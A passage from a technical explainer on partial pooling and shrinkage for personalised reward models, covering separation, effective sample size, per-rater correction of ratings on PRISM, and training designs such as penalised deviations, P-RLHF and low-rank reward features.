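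| 1 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Segment 6 had the strongest preference for direct answers before shrinkage, and segment 1 has it afterwards. Segment 5's estimate changes sign, from preferring hedged answers to slightly preferring direct ones. Segment 4's own data receive much less weight than segment 1's, but its estimate moves about as far because it was already close to the mean.

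With V = 4/n, the formula for the weight becomes

ω = n / (n + 4/τ²)

Here 4/τ² is 37, so shrinkage acts roughly like adding 37 imaginary comparisons at the shared mean. A segment needs 37 real comparisons before its own data count for half of the estimate. If τ² were 0.4, it would need 10.

The shared mean of 0.51 describes the average segment rather than the average comparison. If we weight the segments by 1/V, as Raj does when averaging raters, the mean is 0.66, because segment 1 gets 51% of the weight instead of 25%. An ordinary reward model trained on all 780 comparisons would learn a value close to 0.66, since it counts every comparison equally. If the true τ² is 0.108, the 1/V-weighted mean has a variance 44% higher than the mean of 0.51. The choice of mean matters most for the sparsest segments. Shrinking toward 0.66 would put segment 6 at 0.77 instead of 0.66.

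The posterior standard deviations in the table treat μ as known, which makes them slightly too small. *Using meta-analytic priors to incorporate external information for study evaluation* (2022) adds the missing term to the variance:

posterior variance = ωV + (1 − ω)² × Var(μ)

In this example Var(μ) is 1/33.58, or 0.030. The correction raises segment 6's posterior standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.32 and hardly affects segment 1's, because the shared mean has so little weight in segment 1's estimate.

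The corrected variance avoids counting a segment's data twice, even though they enter both y and μ. The formulas in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for meta-analysis* (2026) give the same answer by computing the mean from the other segments only and widening the prior to include that mean's uncertainty. For segment 6, the other five segments have a mean of 0.47, and the prior variance rises from 0.108 to 0.140. Combining this prior with the segment's ten comparisons again gives an estimate of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.32. This calculation still treats τ² as known, whereas a fully Bayesian analysis would also average over its plausible values.

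### When all five comparisons agree

The formula works only if y and V are finite, and in very sparse segments both are often infinite. When a segment's raters all agree, as the five raters did, its own log-odds are infinite. The estimated p is 100%, so p(1 − p) is zero and V is infinite too. If the true preference is 70%, about 17% of segments with five comparisons will be unanimous one way or the other.

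Statisticians call this separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that, in logistic regression, the maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite component exactly when the data are separated. When a segment compares several responses, unanimity on one pair isn't required. Fang and colleagues give a condition that Ford proved in 1957: the estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group beat one in the other. A single response that never lost violates this condition, and such responses are common when a segment has only a few comparisons.

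The remedy is to combine the prior with the actual votes instead of with a normal approximation to them. For five votes out of five and a prior centred on zero, the most probable θ maximises

5 log σ(θ) − θ² / (2τ²)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

5(1 − σ(θ)) = θ / τ²

The left side is the pull of the five votes, and the right side is the pull of the prior. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a few steps of trial and error are enough to solve it. Setting τ² = 0.25 gives θ = 0.48 and an estimated preference of 62%, while τ² = 1 gives θ = 1.18 and a preference of 76%.

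For k votes out of n and a shared mean μ, the equation becomes

k − nσ(θ) = (θ − μ) / τ²

With μ = −0.85 and τ² = 1, the equation gives 68%, the same estimate that the ridge penalty produced for the five raters. If a seventh segment joined the six above and chose the direct answer five times out of five, the equation with μ = 0.51 and τ² = 0.108 would give 67%, compared with 62% for a segment with no data.

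The posterior variance is approximately 1 / (np(1 − p) + 1/τ²), with p evaluated at the solution. For τ² = 1, the standard deviation is 0.73, and a 95% interval for the preference runs from about 44% to 93%.

Builders can get a finite estimate without choosing τ² by using Firth's correction, a different penalty based on the Jeffreys prior. For a single log-odds, this is equivalent to adding half a vote to each side, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. It isn't partial pooling, because it pulls the estimate toward 50% regardless of what other segments prefer and how much they differ.

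A builder whose software fits only ordinary logistic regression can still apply the Gaussian prior. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) describes how to add two artificial observations for each penalised parameter, one for each outcome. Both have the value 1/s for that parameter and zero for all others, where s is usually 10. Each has a weight of 2s²/τ², which is 800 for τ² = 0.25. These large weights don't overwhelm the five real votes, because the small value 1/s makes each artificial observation nearly uninformative before weighting. According to the same paper, analysts usually leave the intercept unpenalised, which keeps predicted probabilities right on average. In a segmented reward model, the shared value corresponds to the intercept.

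### Which comparisons a segment has

Two segments with 100 comparisons each can have very different sampling variances. Suppose the builder is estimating how much a segment values directness, and x is the difference in directness between the two responses in a pair. The formula that Shen and colleagues use then reduces to

1/V = Σ x² p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over the segment's comparisons. Two equally direct responses have x = 0 and reveal nothing about the value of directness, however many people compare them. If only 20 of the 100 pairs differ in directness, each by one unit, V is about 4/20, not 4/100. Pairs that differ by half a unit provide a quarter of the information each.

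The factor p(1 − p) makes predictable comparisons less informative. If 95% of people would choose the same response, a comparison carries 0.048 units of information, about a fifth of the maximum, which occurs when people are evenly split.

When the unknowns are the rewards of particular responses, how the comparisons connect those responses also matters. Suppose a segment compared A with B 50 times and B with C twice, but never compared A with C. Its estimate of the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the two measured gaps, so the variances add: 4/50 + 4/2 = 2.08. Dividing 4 by the total of 52 comparisons would give 0.08, which is 27 times too small. If the 52 comparisons were split evenly between the two pairs, the variance would be 0.31. Fang and colleagues describe research that handles the general case by representing the information as a network whose links are the compared pairs.

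Similarly, in Raj's model of raters, the sampling variance of a rater's slope is the noise variance divided by both the number of ratings and the spread of the reward model's scores for the rated responses, so a rater who saw only good responses has a poorly determined slope even after many ratings.

A builder who is still collecting data can therefore raise a sparse segment's ω without increasing the amount collected, by showing its members pairs that differ in the relevant quality and whose outcome is uncertain. Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs on two datasets with three language models. Two methods based on the information in the reward model's final layer were among the most accurate and stable. However, Shen and colleagues trained a single reward model for everyone, so the size of the benefit for sparse segments is unknown.

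### Repeated judgements and effective sample size

V = 4/n also assumes independent comparisons. If the segment is a country and one person supplies ten of its comparisons, those ten partly repeat that person's taste and show less about the country than ten people's would. The usual correction divides n by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of judgements per rater, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements from the same rater. All n judgements count in full when ρ = 0, while each rater's judgements together count as one when ρ = 1.

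Suppose ρ is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, and segment 1's 400 comparisons came from 20 raters who made 20 each. The design effect is then 4.8 and the effective sample size is 83, so V rises from 0.01 to 0.048 and ω falls from 0.92 to 0.69. If one rater made all ten of segment 6's comparisons, they would carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and ω would fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

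As the number of comparisons from one person, m, grows, their effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 in this example, so ω can't exceed 0.12. One comparison from each of ten people provides more information about the segment than any number of comparisons from one person.

The effect can be very large when one judge sees the same item repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge each answer ten times. On the balanced part of their benchmark, the correlations between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their settings, a standard error that assumed independence was too small by a factor of about 2.7. These values come from language models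 repeating one task, so they don't apply to people who judge different prompts.

Different judges can also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes on a test of reasoning about sentence pairs. Human raters recruited through one channel and trained on the same instructions could have a milder version of this problem, and counting the raters would not reveal it.

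What counts as a repeat depends on the segment. If the segment is a single rater, the quantity to estimate is that person's consistent taste, and their judgements on different prompts are separate evidence about it. Pairs from a single prompt, like the six from the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, still provide overlapping evidence.

A builder who has the raw data can estimate the variance without specifying ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that adds the products of deviations for each pair of scores in the same cluster to the usual squared standard error of an average. Here the scores are the votes, each rater is a cluster, and the average is the segment's preference share. Dividing the standard error by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds, and squaring the result gives V.

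This works for segments with many raters but fails for sparse ones, where it matters most. When a segment has only one rater, the deviations from that rater's own average sum to zero, and the added products cancel almost the entire variance. The clustered standard error is then close to zero and ω is close to 1, so the segment with the least evidence gets almost no shrinkage. For such segments, it is safer to estimate ρ from the segments with many raters and use the design effect.

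## Correcting rater scores after the reward model is trained

A builder can apply the shrinkage weight to an already trained reward model. A small correction for each rater converts the unchanged model's rewards into predictions of the scores that rater would give. The most direct example is per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), which Raj presented at an ICML workshop in 2026.

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between rewards, so rewards must be converted before they can be compared with ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a standard method, which fits a scale and an offset on responses with known labels and applies them to every reward. PEBS gives each rater a separate scale and offset and shrinks these toward the group's overall values.

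### The algorithm step by step

PEBS uses the rating model introduced earlier, in which rater j's rating is α_j × r + β_j plus noise.

1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons and freeze it. Raj's main model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned from 26,876 PRISM pairs. It ranked 64.0% of the pairs from held-out users correctly.
2. Set aside part of each rater's ratings for fitting. Score the same responses with the reward model and subtract the rater's average score from each one. Call the result x.
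3. Fit a straight line through each rater's ratings by least squares. Since x averages zero, the estimated offset is simply the rater's average rating, and the estimated slope is Σ(x × rating) / Σx².
4. Compute the sampling variances. With n ratings and noise variance σ², V is σ²/n for the offset and σ²/(n × Var(x)) for the slope.
5. Average the slopes over raters, weighting each by 1/V, to get the shared slope. Estimate τ² as the variance of the raters' slopes minus the average V, or as zero if that is negative. Do the same for the offsets.
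6. Compute ω = τ²/(τ² + V) for each rater's slope and offset, and shrink each toward its shared value.
7. To predict a new rating, subtract the rater's average score from the new reward, multiply by the shrunk slope and add the shrunk offset.

The correction requires no further training, and scoring a new response takes only one extra multiplication and a couple of additions. Subtracting the rater's average score makes the errors in slope and offset uncorrelated, so PEBS can shrink the two separately.

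An offset computed this way reflects both the rater's harshness and the quality of the answers they rated. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so someone who asked difficult questions and got poor answers will also give low ratings on average. This is harmless when predicting that person's ratings of similar conversations, but it would mislead a builder who used the offsets to judge which raters are strict or lenient.

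### How much weight PRISM's raters get

The raters in Raj's analysis had between 6 and 144 ratings each. He estimates the between-rater variance of the offsets at 115.7 and the residual standard deviation at 23.5 points, so σ² is about 552 and the offset's weight is

ω = n / (n + 552/115.7) = n / (n + 4.8)

The table applies this to a rater whose average rating is 20 points below everyone else's. It also gives the weights from a second pair of variances, which come from PRISM-X.

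| Ratings | V of the offset | ω | Offset after shrinkage | ω with PRISM-X variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | −11.1 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | −16.1 | 0.86 |
| 46 | 12.0 | 0.91 | −18.1 | 0.93 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | −19.4 | 0.98 |

These weights are illustrative, mainly because 23.5 is the spread of ratings around one global line, which includes differences between raters. V should use the spread of a rater's ratings around that rater's own line. If the 23.5 included all of the offset variance, the right figure would be 20.9, and the weight at six ratings would rise to 0.61. Correlation between a rater's ratings would lower the weight, and all six may come from one PRISM conversation.

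In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had returning participants rate each of four language models in four kinds of conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A regression with a separate intercept for each person gave a variance of 144 for the intercepts and 476 for the residuals, so the standard deviation between people was 12.0 points, compared with 10.8 in Raj's estimate. This is a useful check on the spread of offsets, but it doesn't replicate PEBS, because the people were a subset of the same sample, they rated whole conversations, and the regression used no reward model.

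Slopes get less weight than offsets when data are sparse. According to Raj, V for the noisiest slope in PRISM is about four times τ², so that slope gets a weight of 0.2.

"Noise" in these formulas means everything the line fails to predict, including raters' real opinions about responses. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM's participants gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the rest, a gap of about 28 points. A language model that judged the same responses scored the chosen ones only about 5 points higher. If a reward model separates responses as weakly as that judge, σ² includes most of what a rater likes and dislikes. A better reward model would reduce σ², which would give each rater's own data more weight.

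### How much the error falls

Raj tested PEBS on the 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings. He randomly divided each person's ratings into five parts and predicted the ratings in each part using a correction fitted on the other four. He measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. The table's errors for the two partial versions of PEBS are calculated from the percentages he reports.

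| Correction | RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One global slope and offset | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| PEBS, slopes only | 25.33 | 0.7% |
| PEBS, offsets only | 23.62 | 7.5% |
| PEBS, both | 23.33 | 8.6% |

PEBS lowered the error by 2.19 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage lowered it by 1.79 points, so most of the benefit comes from treating raters individually, and shrinkage adds the other 0.40. This is roughly what one would expect when so many raters have dozens of ratings and weights above 0.9. Shrinkage matters much more for raters with only a few ratings.

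Offsets account for most of the gain. Shrunk offsets alone did slightly better than complete separate lines, so on balance the unshrunk slopes added more noise than information. Knowing every offset exactly would reduce the *squared* error by their variance, 115.7, which is the most that correcting offsets can achieve. Correcting offsets alone reduced it by about 94, or 81% of that maximum, so collecting more ratings per person could recover only the remaining fifth.

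Random splitting makes the test easier than real use, since ratings from one conversation can end up in both the fitting and test parts. If somebody was annoyed during a conversation, their low ratings in the fitting part help predict their low ratings in the test part. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain from PEBS fell from 8.58% to 5.88% (95% confidence interval 5.17% to 6.63%), and the gain from offsets alone fell to 4.70%. The lower figures are better estimates of the gain when predicting ratings in new conversations.

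On PluriHarms, where 100 people each rated the harmfulness of about 150 items, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. Correcting only the offsets or only the slopes increased the error there, although correcting only the offsets had worked well on PRISM. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because offsets estimated from 150 ratings per person should be precise. On OASST2, a public collection of assistant conversations in which the segments were 1,017 authors, PEBS reduced the error by only 1.21%. It reduced the error for all three reward models that Raj tried on PRISM and PluriHarms, which came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

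All of these results come from one workshop paper with a single author. No independent replication seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

### Why the ranking can't change

Let a rater have a positive slope a and an offset b. The corrected scores of responses A and B are a × r(A) + b and a × r(B) + b, and their difference is

[a × r(A) + b] − [a × r(B) + b] = a × [r(A) − r(B)]

Because a is positive, the difference has the same sign as r(A) − r(B), so the response with the higher reward still has the higher score, and ties stay tied. Pair accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a and b don't affect it. Raj measured 68.34% accuracy on his evaluation pairs both with the global correction and with PEBS.

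Averaging the corrected scores over raters doesn't reorder responses either, because the average for a response is ā × r + b̄, which is also a line with a positive slope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also describes a more flexible correction, isotonic regression, which replaces the straight line with a step function that never decreases. It can create ties, but it can't put a lower-reward response ahead of a higher-reward one.

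The proof fails if a slope is negative, because the correction then reverses the rater's ranking. A line fitted separately to six ratings could easily have a negative slope by chance, though shrinkage toward a positive mean makes this less common. A builder should still check for negative slopes before deploying the corrections, because six ratings are weak evidence that a person prefers whatever everyone else dislikes.

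PEBS therefore doesn't help a developer who uses rewards only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. It also does little to improve predicted preference probabilities, because these depend on the slope and not the offset, and on PRISM the slopes added only about one percentage point to the reduction in rating error.

Offsets matter when a system uses the score itself, for example by showing a response only if its predicted rating exceeds 60, or when someone compares scores from different people. Suppose 50 PRISM-X participants had rated one language model and 50 others had rated another. With a standard deviation of 12 points between people, the two groups' average offsets would typically differ by about 2.4 points. The personalised model led the pooled one by 1.5 points in that study, so differences in harshness could easily have hidden its lead. Kirk and colleagues avoided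 the problem by having every participant rate all the models.

The proof concerns the corrected scores of a fixed reward model. Raj also relabeled preference pairs with corrected scores and trained new language models on those pairs. These new models can rank responses differently.

### Borrowing from similar raters

A model that reads a user's history can change the ranking. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning. It receives a sample of the user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria for the current prompt, and scores each response against those criteria.

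P-GenRM also uses data from other users. It groups embeddings of the written descriptions into 50 clusters, or "prototypes". To score a response for one user, it generates several sets of criteria from that user's history and several more from the histories of the most similar users in the same cluster. The final score is the response's average score under the user's own criteria plus its average score under the other users' criteria.

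This resembles partial pooling, with similar users in place of the whole population. But the two averages get equal weight for every user, whether they have made three past choices or a hundred. PEBS would give a user's own data much more weight at a hundred choices than at three.

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on a subset of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for comparisons where personalisation should help, so these accuracies are not comparable with other results on PRISM. All rows use Llama 3.1 8B, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.9 points.

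| Scoring method | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward model | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one set of the user's own criteria | 65.3% |
| 16 sets of the user's own | 66.7% |
| 32 sets of the user's own | 67.7% |
| 16 of the user's own and 8 from similar users | 68.1% |
| 16 of the user's own and 16 from similar users | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 57.7% |

Adding eight similar users to the user's own 16 sets raised accuracy by 1.4 points, which could be chance given those standard errors. Adding 16 similar users lowered it by 2.1 points. Using similar users alone did worse than the ordinary pooled model, so these clusters are a poor substitute for a user's own history. Much of the improvement came from repeatedly drafting the user's own criteria and averaging the results.

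Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on users with short histories, using a question-answering dataset called LaMP-QA. P-GenRM ranked the responses of six language models, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for a far larger general-purpose model. The correlations are consistent with comparing two rankings of six items, where the smallest possible step is 0.057. The lead in the average equals one such step in one of three subject areas. Three language models produced the reference ranking, so the test doesn't show whether real users would agree with it.

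In Raj's own comparison, P-GenRM reduced rating error by 8.13% with whole conversations held out, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. Raj describes the P-GenRM entry as clustering users into prototypes and then fitting a least-squares line for each prototype. Zhang and colleagues report pair accuracy instead of rating error, so the 8.13% figure comes only from Raj's implementation.

If the result holds up, shrinking toward the average of similar raters may work better than shrinking toward everyone's average. The two methods would also be easy to combine. A builder could use a prototype's line as the shared value and shrink each member's line toward it, computing ω as before. The clusters would have to come from feedback, since demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in PRISM's slopes and offsets.

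### Raters with only a few ratings

PEBS gives a person with no ratings the shared slope and offset. Raj varied the number of ratings per person and found that PEBS did worse than the global correction at around three ratings and better from five onward. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the global correction. His rule is to use the global correction until a rater has five ratings and then switch to PEBS.

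The formula for ω doesn't predict the dip near three ratings, which Raj attributes to the trade-off between bias and variance in ω. With the right variances, a shrunk estimate has a lower expected squared error than the shared value for any number of ratings. Some input to the formula must therefore be wrong for these raters, and V is probably too small. Three PRISM ratings will often concern responses to a single prompt, and treating them as independent understates V. Estimating σ² separately for each rater would make the problem worse, because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom to estimate the noise. Three ratings that happened to fall almost on a line would give a V near zero and hardly any shrinkage.

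A builder can guard against both problems by estimating one σ² from all raters and reducing n for ratings from the same conversation. Correcting only the offset at first also makes sense, at least on data like PRISM, where slopes contribute little. The threshold of five may be too low for new conversations because Raj measured it with random splits.

Results with automated judges also suggest caution about fitting lines to small samples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fits a slope and an offset to bring language models' scores closer to human scores, and tests them on the remaining items over 500 random resamples. With fewer than roughly 40 human-rated items, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. Those fits did not shrink toward a shared line, so they resemble Raj's separate lines more than PEBS.

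### Ratings with few categories

PEBS assumes that each rater's scale is a stretched or shifted version of a common scale and that the noise is roughly normal. Ratings on a slider from 1 to 100 fit these assumptions reasonably well, while MultiPref's five-point ratings of preference strength do not. Raj used the variances in MultiPref to forecast a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. His forecasts for four datasets with continuous ratings were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gains.

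He blames the violated assumption of normality. Five ordered categories cause a second difficulty too, because a strict rater's ratings can't all be lower by the same amount. Models for ordinal data handle this by shifting the odds of each category instead of the rating itself. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, for ratings of summaries from 1 to 5:

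log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = q − s_j − d − k_c

Here q is the quality of the summary, s_j is the severity of rater j, d is the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect, and k_c is the threshold between categories c and c + 1. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same type of model to judgements of hateful comments, also putting raters, comments and questions on one log-odds scale.

A small example shows why one offset isn't enough. Suppose d is zero and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A rater with severity 0 gives a summary of quality 0 an average score of 3.00, and a rater with severity 1 gives it 2.13, a difference of 0.87. For a summary of quality 3, their averages are 4.79 and 4.48, only 0.31 apart, because both raters' scores are close to the top of the scale. An offset of −0.87 would therefore be much too large for summaries of quality 3, and one of −0.31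 would be too small for summaries of quality 0.

The builder can shrink a rater's severity, s_j, instead of the offset. As with five unanimous votes, a rater who has only ever given fives has no finite severity estimate from the ratings alone, so the builder should combine a Gaussian prior on s_j with the likelihood of the actual ratings. Raj suggests, but did not test, two other extensions of PEBS for ordinal data, based on beta-binomial or Student-t distributions.

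### Base models that made the error worse

The largest increases in error came from HelpSteer2, where the five rated qualities stand in for raters. Raj took four base language models, trained a small add-on for each to predict only the coherence rating, and applied PEBS. Compared with the global correction, PEBS reduced the error on held-out coherence ratings by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B and by 20% with Mistral-Small-22B. It increased the error by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B and by 171%, to 2.7 times as large, with Llama-3-8B.

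The pattern changed when the add-ons were trained on verbosity instead. The coherence error fell by about 42% or 43% on all four models, while the verbosity error rose by between 33% and 84%. So the base model alone can't explain the losses.

The predictions of the two models that failed on coherence had standard deviations of only 0.23 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.47 for Mistral-Small. Such a small Var(x) makes the slope hard to estimate precisely. Raj presents the narrow spread as an observed pattern and doesn't claim that it caused the losses. The figures for Llama, Mistral and Yi also come from a single training run each.

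This experiment is weaker evidence about human raters than the size of the losses might suggest, because it estimates τ² from only five pseudo-raters, whereas PRISM has 1,394 raters. A different Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced gains on both PRISM and PluriHarms. Still, a builder should check that the frozen reward model's scores are spread out before fitting any slopes, and should compare held-out errors with those of the global correction each time the base model changes.

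### How long a correction lasts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of rewards as the language model improves, which invalidates a conversion fitted on an earlier version's responses. PEBS would then be applying each rater's line to rewards outside the range used to fit it. If ratings level off near the top of the scale, the line will predict scores that are too high. Retraining the reward model can also change the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubled, the correct slopes would halve, but the offsets would stay the same because, with centred scores, they are average ratings.

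Raj's closest test fitted the corrections on the earliest 80% of ratings and predicted the latest 20%, for a gain of 7.55%. All the ratings come from one study of the same 21 language models, so the test doesn't cover better responses or how a person changes over years. A harder test could use PRISM and PRISM-X to check whether the people who rated harshly in the first study still did so two years later.

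## Building shrinkage into the training of the reward model

PEBS leaves the reward model's ranking of responses unchanged. If a segment ranks responses differently from everyone else, the reward model needs a component specific to that segment, and training has to shrink that component's effect when the segment has little data. The table lists the main designs.

| Design | Shared | Specific to the segment | What limits the segment's part |
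|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised deviation | The main reward | A deviation from it | The ridge penalty |
| Shared features | A set of reward features | One weight per feature | The number of features |
| Clusters | One reward per cluster | Membership of a cluster | The number of clusters |
| Learned prior | The networks that turn feedback into a reward | A distribution over a short vector | The weight on a penalty for leaving the prior |
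| In-context adaptation | The whole network | Past choices, placed in the prompt | No explicit setting |
| No segment term | The whole network | Nothing | The length of training and weight decay |

### Penalised deviations

The simplest design adds a deviation to the shared reward, so that segment u's reward is r(x, y) + d_u(x, y). Training fits both parts together by minimising

Σ −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected) + λ Σ ‖d_u‖²

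The first sum runs over all comparisons and uses the reward of the segment that made each one. The second runs over segments, and ‖d_u‖² is the sum of the squared parameters in a segment's deviation. This extends the five-rater example from one parameter to many. If the training code averages the log loss over all comparisons instead of summing it and λ stays the same, each comparison added from other segments strengthens the pull on a sparse segment.

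Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use this design to predict which of two generated images a person will prefer. A shared network scores each image on 50 dimensions, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The user's weights are G + b_u, where G is common to all users and b_u is the user's deviation. If Δs is the difference between the chosen and rejected images' scores, training maximises

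Σ log σ((G + b_u)ᵀ Δs) − γ Σ ‖b_u‖²

and γ controls the pull. G has no penalty of its own, so at the optimum the deviations sum to zero and G is the plain average of the users' fitted weights. The six segments worked through earlier have the same property, since their shrunk estimates average 0.51, which is the shared mean.

Bai and colleagues built the 50 dimensions from a vision-language model's labels of 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood. They then alternated between fitting the users' weights and improving the shared network. They tested the method on the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image preferences, and held out 50 pairs per person. One set of weights for everyone ranked 69.5% of the held-out pairs correctly, while G + b_u ranked 77.1% correctly. In a separate test of the penalty, accuracy peaked at about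 77.3% with γ = 0.03 and fell to about 74.7% with γ = 1.

A variant that fitted the global weights first, and then fitted each user's weights with a pull toward the global ones, reached 76.7%. Both versions use shrinkage, so the 0.4-point gap reflects the benefit of fitting the two sets of weights together and doesn't show how much shrinkage adds over separate weights. The users with the least data, those with 11 to 20 training pairs, gained nothing from the joint fit, though one would expect it to help them most.

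The gain from individual weights is much larger than anything Eldagla and colleagues found for text. People's tastes may differ more in images than in text. These users also had plenty of data, and 390 of the 631 had more than 60 training pairs each. But Bai and colleagues split the data by pair rather than by prompt, so a test pair could share its prompt with a training pair. A user's weights could partly reflect what suits that user's favourite subjects.

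### A user vector with a shared loss

Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF) also splits each user into a shared part and an offset, but holds the offset back in a less direct way. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user a vector e_u = e_0 + o_u. The reward model receives this vector in front of the text, as if it were an extra word. For an unknown user it receives e_0 alone. The loss for one comparison is

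−α log σ(reward gap with e_u) − (1 − α) log σ(reward gap with e_0)

The second term trains the model to predict the same choice without knowing who made it. With α = 1 that term disappears. Lowering α puts more weight on what users have in common, but it doesn't act like a ridge penalty, because o_u doesn't appear in the second term. For a given shared network, the offset that best fits a user's comparisons is the same at α = 0.5 as at α = 1. Five unanimous comparisons could still make an offset keep growing until training ends.

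Li and colleagues trained on 23,292 comparisons that the ten most active workers made between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested on new comparisons by those ten workers and by workers outside the training data.

| Reward model | Workers in the training data | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no user vector | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Individual offsets, α = 1 | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Individual offsets, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 60.7% |
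| Five clusters, α = 1 | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Five clusters, α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 59.9% |

Individual offsets without the shared loss did worse than the ordinary reward model, even though the workers with offsets supplied more than 2,000 comparisons each on average. With the shared loss, the offsets beat the ordinary model by 1.45 points. The gain was the same on workers for whom the model had no offset, so it may not come from anything the model learned about individuals. It could come from a better shared part of the model or from chance differences between training runs.

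### A few weights on shared features

Another way to protect a sparse segment is to give it fewer parameters. The reward becomes

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of d features that the network learns from everybody, and w_u is a list of d weights for user u. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, from Google DeepMind, let the weights take any value. LoRe requires them to be non-negative and sum to one. According to Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, another method called PReF starts from a matrix factorisation of the preferences and adds a ridge penalty.

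The main setting is d, also called the rank. If d is as large as the number of raters, each rater can have a private feature, and the model can amount to a separate reward model for each rater. If d is small, raters can differ only in the ways the shared features allow, which reduces variance but doesn't pull any rater toward the average.

Suppose three qualities matter, a user's own data suggest unusual weights for all three, and the data are equally informative about each. The table compares a ridge penalty that gives the user's data a shrinkage weight of 0.25 with a rank restriction that allows users to differ only in directness and warmth.

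| | Directness | Warmth | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all users | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User's own estimate | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| After the ridge penalty | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| After the rank restriction | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The ridge penalty moves every weight three quarters of the way to the average. The rank restriction removes the weight on detail and leaves the others unchanged. The rank restriction would have the same effect whether the user's estimate came from five comparisons or 5,000, whereas the ridge penalty would have less effect as the data grew. LoRe's constraint keeps a user's weights within bounds, but a few unanimous choices can still put all the weight on one feature.

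With few comparisons, the restriction may not produce a finite estimate. Barreto and colleagues adapt to a new user by freezing the features and fitting w_u by unpenalised logistic regression. In one test they fitted 32 weights to ten comparisons. Some set of 32 weights can almost always rank ten pairs correctly, so the best-fitting weights are infinite, as they were for five unanimous votes. The fitted weights therefore depend on where the optimiser starts and when it stops.

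Their method nonetheless ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly after ten comparisons from a new user. The test used artificial users, who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and chose perfectly consistently. The researchers also fitted new weights to the last layer of an ordinary reward model, which did no better than leaving it unchanged. The shared features therefore have to come from training that distinguishes between raters, at least when the raters differ this much.

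Barreto and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new users. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed number of comparisons, it is tightest when each comparison comes from a different, independently drawn rater. This favors recruiting many raters to learn good shared features, though a single comparison from a rater gives little information about that person's own weights.

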